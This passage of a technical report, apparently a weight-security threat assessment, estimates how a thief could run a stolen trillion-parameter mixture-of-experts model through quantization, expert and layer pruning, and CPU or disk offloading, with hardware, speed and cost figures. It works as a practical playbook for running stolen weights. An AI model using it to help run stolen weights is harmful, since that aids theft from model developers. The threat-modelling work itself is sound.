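Longer answers can also cancel the speed gained from quantization. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model generated 28 tokens per second at 4 bits and 21.5 at its original 8 bits. At those speeds, a 4-bit answer that was 30 percent longer would take as long as the 8-bit one. Cutting K3's experts to 2 bits would gain even less, raising its single-user speed ceiling by only about 11 percent.

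### Little slack in a model trained for 4 bits

A model trained at 16 bits can shrink a lot before it gets much worse, because most of the digits in each weight hardly affect the output. Shrinking Qwen3.5-397B's experts to less than a third of their size lowered its average score by 1.3 points. A model that has been through quantization-aware training has less room to shrink further, because the training has already adapted it to lower precision.

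The original Kimi K2-Instruct stored its weights at 8 bits. ubergarm, in *Great quality model! Very low perplexity!*, measured a perplexity of 2.951 for an 8-bit version and 2.969 for the best 4-bit one, an increase of only 0.6 percent. Another 4-bit version was 3.7 percent worse. But K2.6 already comes at about 4.5 bits, and halving that does far more damage. The table combines ubergarm's K2.6 results, from *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF*, with Unsloth's results for K3.

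| Model | Size | Average bits per weight | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.6 | 584 GB | 4.5 | 1.84 | – |
| K2.6 | 494 GB | 3.8 | 1.90 | 3% |
| K2.6 | 417 GB | 3.2 | 1.98 | 7% |
| K2.6 | 353 GB | 2.8 | 2.22 | 20% |
| K2.6 | 290 GB | 2.3 | 2.67 | 45% |
| K2.6 | 235 GB | 1.8 | 3.33 | 80% |
| K3 | 1,560 GB | 4.5 | 1.46 | – |
| K3 | 861 GB | 2.5 | 1.74 | 19% |
| K3 | 711 GB | 2.0 | 2.13 | 46% |
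| K3 | 649 GB | 1.9 | 2.36 | 62% |
| K3 | 594 GB | 1.7 | 2.58 | 77% |

The two models degrade similarly as the number of bits falls, though K3 can go slightly lower than K2.6 for the same loss of quality. K2.6 can shrink by about a quarter with fairly little loss, but the loss grows quickly below 3 bits.

Even converting a model from one 4-bit format to another can make it worse, because the values the new format can represent don't line up with the old ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also has 4-bit experts, and Grella found that converting them to a different format with slightly more bits raised perplexity from 3.15 to 3.20.

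K3 can still be shrunk slightly, because Moonshot kept 2 percent of its weights at 16 bits. Storing most of these at 8 bits saves 50 GB, and Unsloth measured no increase in perplexity. This change would also reduce the data read per token from 137 GB to about 85 GB, raising the maximum single-user speed on eight B300s from 467 to about 750 tokens per second.

Perplexity is only a rough guide to ability. Grella's nine-value version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a perplexity of 3.72, well above the other converted version's 3.20, yet it answered 86 of 100 general knowledge questions correctly, while the other version answered 84. Unsloth also reports that compressed versions of K3 agree with the original on the most likely next token 90 percent of the time at 861 GB and 79 percent at 594 GB. *Measuring Model Quantisation Quality with KL Divergence* (2026) points out that measures based on single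 tokens miss how small differences build up over a long answer, so these figures may understate the loss of quality in long answers.

The damage seems to depend more on the final number of bits per parameter than on the size of the cut. Llama-3.1-70B lost 3.4 points when Dadgarnia and colleagues cut it from 16 bits to 2.13. K2.5 started at only 4.5 bits and lost 4.8 points at 2.13, though on a different set of tests. If this holds generally, a thief can estimate the memory they need better from the parameter count than from the size of the stolen files. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model stolen at 16 bits would be a 5.6 TB download, but the thief could cut it to about 1.5 TB, the size K3 starts at, with little loss.

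### What K3 fits on after compression

| Version of K3 | Size | Smallest machine that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's release | 1,560 GB | 8 B300s or 16 H200s |
| MoESQ format (calculated) | 1,050 GB | 8 B200s |
| QuantTrio, 2.5 bits | 965 GB | 8 H200s |
| Unsloth, 1.7 bits | 594 GB | 3 B300s |
| hudabey, with 7% of experts deleted | 540 GB | 2 B300s |

QuantTrio ran its version on a single H200 node, half of what the original needs. The model generated 57 tokens per second for one user and over 800 in total for 64 simultaneous users, with room for about 729,000 tokens of context. QuantTrio rounded most of the experts to 2 bits without using any sample text and reports no benchmark scores. The error it measured in the weights rose from 0.04 at 4 bits to 0.18 at 3 bits and 0.45 at 2 bits, so the model may have lost a good deal of ability.

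Unsloth's smallest version of K3 is slightly too large for a server with two B300s (576 GB). hudabey made a 580 GB version, then deleted 7 percent of the experts to reach 540 GB, with no clear further rise in perplexity. That would leave about 18 GB free on each chip, enough for one user with a fairly long text. K3 can fit on two accelerators, but K2.5's results suggest that hard reasoning would suffer badly at that precision.

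## Can experts or layers be removed without retraining?

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights rather than storing them all at lower precision, as quantization does. In a mixture-of-experts model, whole experts are the easiest parts to delete. hudabey removed 7 percent of K3's experts, and others have removed half or more without retraining.

### How to choose the experts

Expert pruning takes four steps:

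1. Run sample text through the model. For every token, record which experts the router chose, how much weight it gave them and what they produced.
2. Give each expert a score for its importance.
3. Delete the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, along with their entries in the router.
4. Let the router choose among the remaining experts, and rescale its scores so that they add up to one.

In the earlier toy layer, the router chose the second and fourth experts, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4. If the fourth expert is removed, the router chooses the first expert instead, with a score of 0.2. The token still uses two experts, and the output becomes 0.8 · E₂(x) + 0.2 · E₁(x).

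The simplest score counts how often the router chooses an expert. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed a better one at the chip company Cerebras. REAP measures how much an expert contributes when the router does choose it:

S_j = average of g_j(x) × ‖E_j(x)‖ over the tokens sent to expert j

Here g_j(x) is the router's weight for the expert, and ‖E_j(x)‖ is the length of the vector the expert produces. Suppose one expert handles 1,000 tokens with an average contribution of 0.1, and another handles ten tokens with an average of 2. Pruning by token count would remove the second expert, while REAP would remove the first because its average contribution is smaller. Removing half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's experts lowered its average coding score from 63.6 to 1.0 when they were chosen by token count, and to 61.9 with REAP.

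REAP scores each expert separately, although experts work in combination. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) adds the interactions between experts to the score. On models of up to 122 billion parameters, this method outperformed earlier ones most at high pruning rates and on difficult agent tasks.

The rescaling in step 4 suits K3, whose router rescales its scores, but it doesn't suit every model. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, found that it lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points on two small models whose developers had trained the router without it.

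Deleting the experts takes few computing resources. The tool described in vLLM's *REAP expert pruning* processes the model's files piece by piece, without loading the whole model into memory. A thief has to score the experts only once and can then try several pruning rates.

### Why merging does worse than deleting

Merging averages several experts into one instead of discarding any. The trouble is that the router mixes experts differently for each token. If it gives the first of two experts a share r of their combined weight, and the merged expert contains a fixed share α of the first, the squared error is

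(g₁ + g₂)² × (r − α)² × ‖E₁ − E₂‖²

Suppose r is 0.9 for a token of computer code and 0.1 for a French word. A merged expert with α = 0.5 is wrong for both. Deleting an expert affects only the tokens that would have used it and leaves the other experts unchanged.

Merging can still beat REAP on multiple-choice tests. When Lasby and colleagues halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, the best merging method scored 54.2 percent on these tests, compared with 50.3 for REAP and 72.1 for the original model. On coding, the best merging method scored 39.7, REAP 54.1 and the original 55.8.

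A later merging method, REAM, avoids adding the experts' router weights together. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared it with REAP on five tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger. REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in two. Qwen3-30B kept 93.6 percent of its score on writing tasks when REAP removed a quarter of the experts, and 62.5 percent when REAM did. On academic benchmarks, the two methods had been within about a point of each other for the same model.

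Combining deletion with merging and absorbing experts may help a little. *DPMA* (2026) reports that this combination raised a small model's average multiple-choice accuracy to 48.0 percent, from 45.7 percent with deletion alone.

### Scores of pruned models with hundreds of billions of parameters

Lasby and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-Coder-480B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. All scores in the table are percentages. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

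| Model | Test | Original | 25% of experts removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Coding | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | SWE-bench Verified | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Tool use | 69.0 | 69.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Multiple choice | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 | Coding | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Kimi K2 | SWE-bench Verified | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
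| Kimi K2 | Tool use | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Kimi K2 | Multiple choice | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

Removing half the experts barely reduced coding performance, probably because the sample text included a lot of code and records of agents fixing software. General knowledge declined more. So did K2's tool use in multi-turn conversations, where its score fell from 35.5 to 16.4 even though the sample text included tool calls.

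Larger models aren't always easier to prune. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Benazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models of 30 to 235 billion parameters with roughly a fifth to a quarter of their experts removed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 51 percent for Qwen3-235B but by only 29 percent for the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B. It almost doubled for MiniMax-M2.

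### K3 with half its experts removed

runrunway, in *Kimi-K3-REAP-448experts*, published a version of K3 that keeps 448 of the 896 experts in each layer. The remaining experts are exact copies of Moonshot's 4-bit weights. The new size follows from the breakdown of K3's memory:

1,446 GB / 2 + 114 GB = 837 GB

That is 46 percent less than the original, but each token still goes through 16 experts per layer and all the attention weights. A single user therefore saves only about 0.6 GB, from the smaller routers. The last three rows of the table are calculated on the assumption that the router uses all the experts evenly.

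| | Original K3 | Half the experts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,560 GB | 837 GB |
| H200s needed | 16 | 8 |
| Free memory per chip on eight B300s | 79 GB | 169 GB |
| Read per token, one user | 137 GB | 136 GB |
| Read per pass, 64 users | 1,101 GB | 763 GB |
| Read per pass, 256 users | 1,543 GB | 833 GB |

A lone user therefore gains capacity but almost no speed. On eight B300s, the speed ceiling rises only from 467 to about 470 tokens per second. Moving to eight H200s lowers it to about 280, because those chips read memory more slowly. However, a thief who previously needed two servers to run K3 would avoid the slow network between them.

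Measurements on other models gave similar results. Benazir and colleagues found that pruning left single-request speed on an H100 nearly unchanged. Lee and colleagues found that, with 500 requests running at once, removing half of Kimi K2.5's experts raised throughput from 2,108 to 3,190 tokens per second, because the chips had fewer experts to read.

runrunway ran no benchmarks on the halved K3, so its performance is unknown. The deleted half of the experts held 37.5 percent of the total REAP score, while deleting only a quarter would have removed 16.6 percent. The loss per expert rises steadily as more are deleted, so there is no obvious stopping point. runrunway chose 50 percent because the resulting model fits on one H200 node.

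### Removing whole layers

Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the model can still run if someone removes a layer. The question is which layers change the vector least. *ShortGPT* (2024) ranks layers by a measure called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x is a token's vector before the layer and y is its vector afterwards. A value of zero means the layer left the vector's direction unchanged. In Llama-2-7B, the nine layers chosen for removal were consecutive, from layer 21 to layer 29 of 32. In Llama-2-13B, the ten chosen layers were also consecutive and near the end.

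*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) compares the vectors before and after each block of consecutive layers, then deletes the block that changes them least. The method can include brief retraining to repair the model. The main evidence for it comes from question-answering tests.

Later research suggests why such cuts can work. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the computations in the second half of a model's layers depend very little on each other. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models of several sizes similarly underuse their layers. One explanation, discussed in *Void in Language Models* (2025), is that a common training technique lets the vectors grow as they pass through the model, so later layers change them relatively little. But the first study also found that nearly all layers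 seem to matter for the token the model is currently writing.

Unlike expert pruning, layer removal would speed up a single user's output. Deleting 23 of K3's 93 layers would save about 390 GB and cut the data read per token by roughly a quarter, which would raise the speed ceiling by about a third. No published tests of this on K3 appear to exist. Such cuts may be riskier in K3 because its layers also use stored summaries of earlier layers, some of which would be missing.

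### Good multiple-choice scores can hide failures in writing

In a typical multiple-choice test, the model only has to rate the answers it is given. A written solution may take thousands of tokens, and an early mistake can affect everything after it.

Ali and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from three small models, using general web text as the sample and replacing each deleted expert with its average output. The models kept 92 to 97 percent of their multiple-choice accuracy, but only 5 to 65 percent of their original scores on GSM8K, which tests school maths, and 0 to 17 percent on coding tests. Many of their programs weren't valid Python. These results are for experts rather than layers, but they are a reason to distrust any pruning method tested only on multiple choice.

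Rasymas and Kvedaras found that pruning often damaged the form of a model's answers more than their content. They had Qwen3-30B write web-page code for marketing emails. Removing half the experts with REAP lowered the average score from 70.2 to 45.3, and 92 percent of the loss came from answers that broke a basic requirement, such as a layout that works on phones. The pruned model's emails that met all the requirements averaged 76.5, compared with 79.2 for the original model's. The number of answers that hit the length limit rose from 6 to 102 out of 2,000. Failures like these would matter to a thief running an agent, because other programs have to read its output.

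### Pruning or quantization at the same size

Deleting half the experts saves about as much memory as halving the bits per weight. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on K2.5, which comes with 4-bit experts. kwanhee's *Kimi-K2.5-REAP50-INT4-W4A16* reports reasoning scores for the same pruned model. The table gives bits per original expert weight, including deleted weights. GSQ's developers measured its GPQA score themselves.

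| Version of K2.5 | Bits per expert weight | Six general tests | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 82.4 | 95.7 | 89.5 | 96.4 |
| Half the experts deleted | 2.25 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 78.8 | 97.8 |
| MoESQ | 2.75 | 79.2 | 84.7 | 76.5 | 96.3 |
| GSQ | 2.13 | 77.7 | – | 76.6 | – |

Pruning did better than either alternative, even though it produced smaller files than MoESQ. It still substantially damaged difficult reasoning, lowering the score on GPQA, a hard science test, by nearly 11 points.

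The result is different for models that start at 16 bits. Benazir and colleagues found that rounding Qwen3-30B to about 4 bits raised its perplexity by 0.7 percent, while pruning raised it by 28.5 percent and saved much less memory. Ali and colleagues compared ways to shrink models further than 4-bit quantization does. On general tasks, two of their three models did better with all experts stored at 3 bits than with a quarter of the experts deleted and the rest stored at 4 bits. The third showed no clear difference in average score. Models quantized to around 2 bits scored 39 to 46 percent, while guessing would score about 40. Models of similar size with half their experts deleted and 4-bit weights scored 49 to 61 percent, though part of this advantage came from storing the attention weights more precisely.

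A thief with a 16-bit model would therefore do best to quantize it to about 4 bits before removing any experts or layers. K3 is already at about 4 bits, so pruning may be a better next step than rounding its experts to 2 bits.

The memory savings from removing experts and quantizing the remaining weights multiply. prometheusAIR's *Kimi-K3-REAP55-IQ1_M-GGUF* leaves out 55 percent of K3's experts and stores the rest of the model at about 2.15 bits per weight. It takes up 343 GB, which leaves plenty of room on two B300s.

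The losses from pruning and quantization also add up, but not always predictably. In Benazir and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B's perplexity was 4.31 originally, 4.41 after 4-bit quantization, 6.50 after pruning and 6.62 after both. Multiplying the two separate increases would predict 6.65, so the methods barely interfered with each other. But MiniMax-M2's perplexity was 13.16 after pruning alone and 10.41 after both, so anyone who combines the methods has to test the final model.

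### Can a thief with one narrow purpose cut far more?

If a thief needs only one skill, they can use sample text from that field to choose which experts to keep. The strongest evidence comes from Ali and colleagues' work on OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. When the experts were chosen using general text, removing a quarter of them cut the model's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, from 45.5 to below 3. With maths problems as the sample text, the model still scored 44.3 after losing half its experts, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 66.8 to 54.0 percent.

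Choosing the right sample text is hard. Benazir and colleagues removed 30 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's experts using four different samples. General web text gave the worst score of the four on one basic coding test, HumanEval, and the best on another, MBPP. Maths text preserved the HumanEval score better than code did.

Even sample text that perfectly matches the tasks may not prevent a loss in performance. Rasymas and Kvedaras took their sample text from the same five tasks they tested, yet Qwen3-30B lost about 30 percent of its score on writing tasks when they removed half the experts. K2's coding scores suggest that larger models may have more experts they can do without.

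A model can completely lose skills that are missing from the sample text used to choose which experts to remove. *Kimi K3 REAP 224experts* is a version of K3 with three quarters of its experts removed, chosen using a sample that was over 99 percent English. It reasons coherently in English, but its Chinese is broken and it garbles proper names. runrunway later added half a million tokens of Chinese to the sample, which changed 9.6 percent of the decisions about which experts to keep. Adding an even larger amount of English changed 3.0 percent. The share of the total REAP score that survived was almost identical with and without the Chinese text, so the damage could not be detected from the score.

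The smallest version, mlx-community's *Kimi-K3 MLX*, keeps 160 of the 896 experts at 2 bits per weight. At 181 GB, it would fit on a single B300. It correctly began a standard programming exercise, but when asked to complete "The capital of France is", it repeated the phrase without naming Paris. Its Chinese output began well but then started repeating itself in a loop.

mlx-community ran only these three prompts, with 40 new tokens each, so the test says little about whether the model could write a long program. By its estimate, a token can reach only about eight of the 16 experts that the full model would have chosen. Making the router use fewer experts per token didn't help, which suggests that the missing facts were in the deleted experts. mlx-community estimates that recovering K3's full ability would take about 376 experts per layer, or 366 GB at 2 bits, but has no benchmark results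 to support that figure.

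## Can the model run from ordinary memory or disk?

Rounding and pruning make a model small enough for a thief's accelerators, but both can make it less capable. Offloading keeps part of the model in the server's ordinary memory or on its disk, so the thief can leave the weights as they are. The model runs more slowly, though, because ordinary memory is slower than accelerator memory and disks are slower still.

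### Moving the weights or moving the work

Software can handle an expert that isn't on the accelerator in two ways. Weight offloading copies the expert to the accelerator over PCIe, the standard link between a graphics card and the rest of a computer. Computation offloading leaves the expert in ordinary memory and does the arithmetic on the server's CPU, so only the token's vector crosses the link.

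For a single user, computation offloading is much faster than copying experts to the GPU. The experts K3 uses for each token total about 26 GB. PCIe 4.0 carries at most 32 GB per second, so copying them would take at least 0.8 seconds per token. With computation offloading, the CPU would read the 26 GB from its own memory. The GPU would send the CPU a vector of 3,584 numbers in each layer and get one back, which adds up to about 1.3 MB per token. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a memory bandwidth of 440 GB per second for a server with two Intel Xeon processors, which would cut the time to 0.06 seconds per token.

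Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement because the CPU has to read only a small part of the weights in server memory for each token. For the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, Chen and colleagues put 17 billion parameters on the accelerator, mainly the attention weights and shared experts that every token uses. The other 654 billion, in the routed experts, stayed in server memory, and each token uses about 20 billion of them. If each token used all 654 billion, the CPU would have to read 32 times as much.

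Any spare accelerator memory can hold the busiest experts. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) describes a setting for how many of these "hot" experts to keep there. K3 might benefit, since it uses its experts very unevenly. *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports that in one layer, the busiest expert handled 57,948 tokens of sample text and the least busy handled 52.

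### How KTransformers made this practical

Computation offloading was slow at first. Chen and colleagues found that, on a server with one Nvidia A100 and two Xeons, existing methods running DeepSeek-V3 processed prompts at 70 tokens per second and generated text at 4.68 tokens per second. One program launched over 7,000 kernels per token, and the launches took up 73 percent of the GPU's time.

The program KTransformers records the whole sequence of GPU kernels once and replays it for every token. For prompt processing, it rearranges the weights in memory to make better use of the matrix circuits in recent Intel CPUs.

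KTransformers also reduces the time the CPU and GPU spend waiting for each other. It uses some experts' results one layer late, so the CPU can compute them while the GPU starts on the next layer's attention. This made DeepSeek-V3 33 percent faster. Delaying six of the eight experts lowered the average score on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, by 0.5 percent, whereas skipping those six lowered it by 13.3 percent.

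### DeepSeek on one server with two gaming cards

Wang and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the chip company Xingyun, built a faster system, presented at the OSDI 2026 conference. Their machine has two AMD EPYC 9355 server processors and 1.15 TB of DDR5, the current generation of ordinary memory, with a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 GB per second. It also has two RTX 5090 gaming cards with 32 GB each. It counts as a single server in this report.

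The table shows the speeds they measured on this machine for one request.

| Software | Model | Bits per weight | Tokens per second, short text | Tokens per second, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' system | DeepSeek-R1 | 8 (original) | 21.5 | about 20 at 32,000 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues' system | Kimi K2 | 8 (original) | 22.4 | – |
| Wang and colleagues' system | DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 | 28 | 19 at 128,000 tokens |
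| KTransformers | DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 | 22 | 15 at 128,000 tokens |

KTransformers' developers published a speed of about 16 tokens per second at 4 bits on their own, slower machine. Wang and colleagues calculated that the software used only half of that machine's memory bandwidth.

Wang and colleagues' gains come partly from better handling of 8-bit weights, for which CPUs have no suitable circuits. Other programs expand the weights to 16 bits in memory, which doubles the space the weights take up. Wang's program expands them inside the processor and applies each block's scale once, after adding up the products. It reads 947 GB per second, 77 percent of the theoretical maximum. The model's scores on two knowledge tests stayed within about 1.2 points of the official ones.

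Weight offloading works better for long prompts. In a 32,000-token prompt, each DeepSeek expert handles about 1,000 tokens on average. That is too much arithmetic for the CPU, but the GPU can process all 1,000 tokens after a single copy of the expert's weights over PCIe. The system streams the experts through the GPU, loading the next ones while the GPU works on the current ones. It processes up to 1,200 prompt tokens per second with one RTX 5090 and 1,800 with two, so a 32,000-token prompt takes less than 30 seconds on one card. Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers would need about 100 seconds.

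Streaming doesn't help with short prompts. Copying all 654 GB of experts over PCIe 5.0 takes at least ten seconds, however short the prompt, so the system uses the CPU for prompts of up to 4,000 tokens.

With two requests, the GPU can work on one request's attention while the CPU works on the other's experts, and each request gets 16.8 tokens per second at 8 bits. In KTransformers, a second request cuts the speed of each from 22.7 to 13.6 tokens per second. But six requests together produce only 1.61 times as many tokens per second as one, so each gets fewer than six. So the machine can serve one or two people well but can't replace a commercial service.

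### What the same split would mean for K3

Nobody appears to have published a test of K3 at its original precision on such a machine, so its speed has to be calculated. K3's routed experts take up 1,446 GB, so the server would need 1.5 TB of memory instead of 1.15 TB. The remaining 114 GB of weights would not fit on two RTX 5090s. A thief could round those weights to about 4 bits, shrinking them to about 30 GB, or buy cards with more memory.

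The time the CPU needs to read 26 GB per token sets the ceiling:

- 1,228 / 26 = 47 tokens per second at the theoretical memory bandwidth
- 947 / 26 = 36 tokens per second at the bandwidth that Wang and colleagues achieved

The GPU's work lowers this further. With DeepSeek, Wang and colleagues measured about 0.35 ms per layer for attention and 0.45 ms for the experts. K3 has more layers and reads about a quarter more expert data per token. Scaling the attention time by the number of layers and the expert time by the data read gives about 33 ms per token for attention and another 33 ms for the experts, or 15 tokens per second. This assumes that K3's attention layers take as long as DeepSeek's, although K3's contain far more weights.

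A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page proposed a cheaper machine with two older AMD processors and DDR4, the previous generation of memory. Its memory bandwidth of about 320 GB per second would limit it to 12 tokens per second. The user expected three to six but had not built the machine.

The measured speeds come from compressed versions of K3. *Kimi K3 GGUF* gives speeds for two of them on a server with eight H100s and 2 TB of memory, and all the experts held in ordinary memory. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* and *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* report two home users' results.

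| K3 version and machine | Tokens written per second | Prompt tokens read per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original precision, Wang and colleagues' machine with more memory | about 15 | – | Calculated |
| Original precision, two older CPUs with DDR4 | 3–6 | 800–1,400 | Untested estimate |
| 594 GB version, server with 2 TB of memory | 11.5 | – | Measured |
| 580 GB version, same server | 6.8 | 3 | Measured |
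| 2-bit version, 768 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 5090s | about 4 | 50–70 | Measured |
| 512 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 6000s | 0.23 | – | Measured |

The compressed versions ran more slowly than the calculation suggests for the original, even though they have much less data to read. At 11.5 tokens per second, the 594 GB version read only about 110 GB of expert weights per second, so memory bandwidth was probably not the bottleneck. llama.cpp's support for K3 was new, and unpacking weights stored in under 2 bits takes extra work. Better software could probably raise these speeds, but 15 tokens per second remains unproven.

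The slowest run probably had to read part of the model from disk. According to Unsloth's guide to Moonshot AI's K3, this happens when the model file is larger than the computer's ordinary and accelerator memory combined.

### Memory is no longer cheap

Wang and colleagues put the price of DDR5 at about $3 per gigabyte, a tenth of the price of accelerator memory, so 1.5 TB would cost about $4,600. In the discussion after K3's release, the user who proposed the DDR4 machine assumed a similar price, but others objected. One said a 32 GB DDR5 server module cost $1,000 or more, which would bring 1.5 TB to about $50,000 or more. Another had seen second-hand 128 GB modules for around $2,000 in DDR5 and $1,800 in DDR4, which would bring 1.5 TB to about $24,000 or $22,000.

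These figures come from forum users, not a price survey, but they suggest that the memory for K3 now costs at least five times what Wang and colleagues' figure implies. Offloading still lets a thief avoid buying a node of data-centre accelerators, but it is expensive.

### Persistent memory and solid-state disks

One way to save money is to use Optane, a discontinued Intel memory that is slower than ordinary memory but much faster than a disk. According to Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks*, a Reddit user called APFrisco bought 768 GB of it second-hand. The machine used 192 GB of ordinary memory as a cache and a 12 GB RTX 3060, and ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 at about four tokens per second. *Discontinued Optane Local LLM Powers a Kimi K2.5 Desktop Run* dates the Reddit post to May 12, 2026, and notes that the speed is the builder's own figure.

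A solid-state disk (SSD) is cheaper than memory but much slower. In an example from Unsloth's *Kimi K2*, a compressed version of Kimi K2 generates five to ten tokens per second when it fits in memory, but less than one when it doesn't.

K3 can even run on a laptop this way. A program called WASTE ran all of K3's experts, rounded to 3 bits, on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, according to its developers on Hugging Face. The program keeps in memory the parts that every token needs and reads the chosen experts from the internal SSD. It generated a token about every three seconds (0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second). Each token needs about 17 GB of expert data, and the SSD delivers less than 13 GB per second. With an external USB disk, each token took 13 seconds.

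Caching recently used experts in memory helps, but *PagedMoE* (2026) reports that disk delays remain substantial with practical amounts of memory. The software can't simply fetch the next layer's experts early, because the router chooses them only after the current layer has finished.

*The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this wait by training small components to choose each layer's experts one token ahead. A 35-billion-parameter model ran from disk at about 20 tokens per second, using 3 GB of active memory, and its average score stayed within a few points of the original's. But the method requires extra training, and K3 is 80 times larger than that model.

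### Why agents suffer most

A coding agent reads far more than it writes. A typical coding session in SemiAnalysis' recordings had 65 turns, each with 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Even with the best possible reuse of earlier input, the model would have to process about 7,100 new input tokens per turn.

The next table applies the measured speeds to such a session. An actual session would be slower, because most of the speeds come from much shorter texts. The laptop's reading speed is 0.47 tokens per second.

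| System | Reading 7,100 new tokens | Writing 444 tokens | 65 turns | Rereading all 142,000 tokens once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on Wang and colleagues' machine | 6 seconds | 22 seconds | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| K3 at 2 bits, 768 GB of memory | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 hours | 40 minutes |
| K3 on the laptop's SSD | 4 hours | 22 minutes | 12 days | 3.5 days |

The last column shows how important it is to keep earlier results. *Dynamic HBM Repartitioning for Multi-Turn MoE Serving* (2026) describes moving a session's KV cache to ordinary memory and restoring it later. K3's state after 142,000 tokens takes up only about 4.4 GB, which PCIe 4.0 could carry back in under 0.2 seconds.

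Offloading can also make room for long texts on a machine whose accelerators could hold the whole model. In one example from *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026), eight Nvidia L4s had room for 124,000 tokens of cache when they held all the experts. Moving some experts to ordinary memory raised this to 1.1 million.

Running several agents at once adds little total throughput. Each decoding step generates only one token per request, as *CCAMoE* (2026) notes, so a handful of requests seldom share an expert. If K3's router chose experts evenly, the CPU would read almost six times as much data to generate one token for each of six requests as it would for a single request.

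For the same reason, speculative decoding could slow K3 down. Checking eight positions at once would require about 194 GB of expert weights. If 4.7 tokens were accepted per pass, that would be 41 GB per token, compared with 26 GB without speculative decoding. The slowdown would be smaller if neighbouring tokens shared experts. WASTE's developers found that about a third of the experts were the same from one token to the next in a 48-billion-parameter Kimi model, but they expect less overlap in K3.

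## How quickly have large models become runnable on modest hardware?

Since 2023, people have usually needed only days to get newly available models running on much smaller machines than their developers used. These models include LLaMA and a Mistral model, the two leaks that RAND counted. Those leaks are the closest public evidence of what happens to stolen weights.

### From LLaMA to DeepSeek-R1

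| Model | Weights out | Smaller machine | Days later | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | March 3, 2023 (leak) | MacBook | 7 | 4 | – | About 4% higher perplexity |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | March 3, 2023 (leak) | Raspberry Pi 4 | about 9 | 4 | 0.1 | The same |
| Miqu, 70 billion | January 28, 2024 (leak) | PC with two gaming cards | 0 | 2–5 | – | Unknown |
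| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | July 23, 2024 | One server with eight H100s | 0 | 8 | – | Very little |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | July 23, 2024 | Two MacBooks | a few | 4 | 2 at most (calculated) | Not measured |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | January 20, 2025 | Two H100s | 7 | 1.6 | 14 | No standard tests |

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights only to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted them publicly for download. Meta had already published a paper describing the model's design, along with code for running it on data-centre GPUs. On March 10, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which rounded the weights to 4 bits and ran the smallest version on a MacBook. It could soon load the 65-billion-parameter version too, which takes up about 40 GB at that precision. Another programmer ran the smallest version on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist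 computer with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token.

An anonymous user posted a leaked Mistral model, called Miqu, on Hugging Face in llama.cpp's format, so anyone with the program could run it that day without further work. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that Mistral had built it from Meta's Llama 2, so its design was already familiar. But the files held only 2 to 5 bits per weight, and the more precise originals never came out. Volunteers converted the files back to 16 bits, which made them easier to work with but could not restore the precision lost in rounding.

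Meta made Llama 3.1 405B easier to run by releasing an 8-bit version that fits on one H100 server. Within days, the start-up Exo Labs had a 4-bit version running across two MacBooks. This was bound to be slow because Llama 3.1 uses all its weights for every token, so even at 4 bits the laptops had to read about 200 GB per token at 400 GB per second. K3 is seven times as large, but running it requires reading less data per token, even in its original format.

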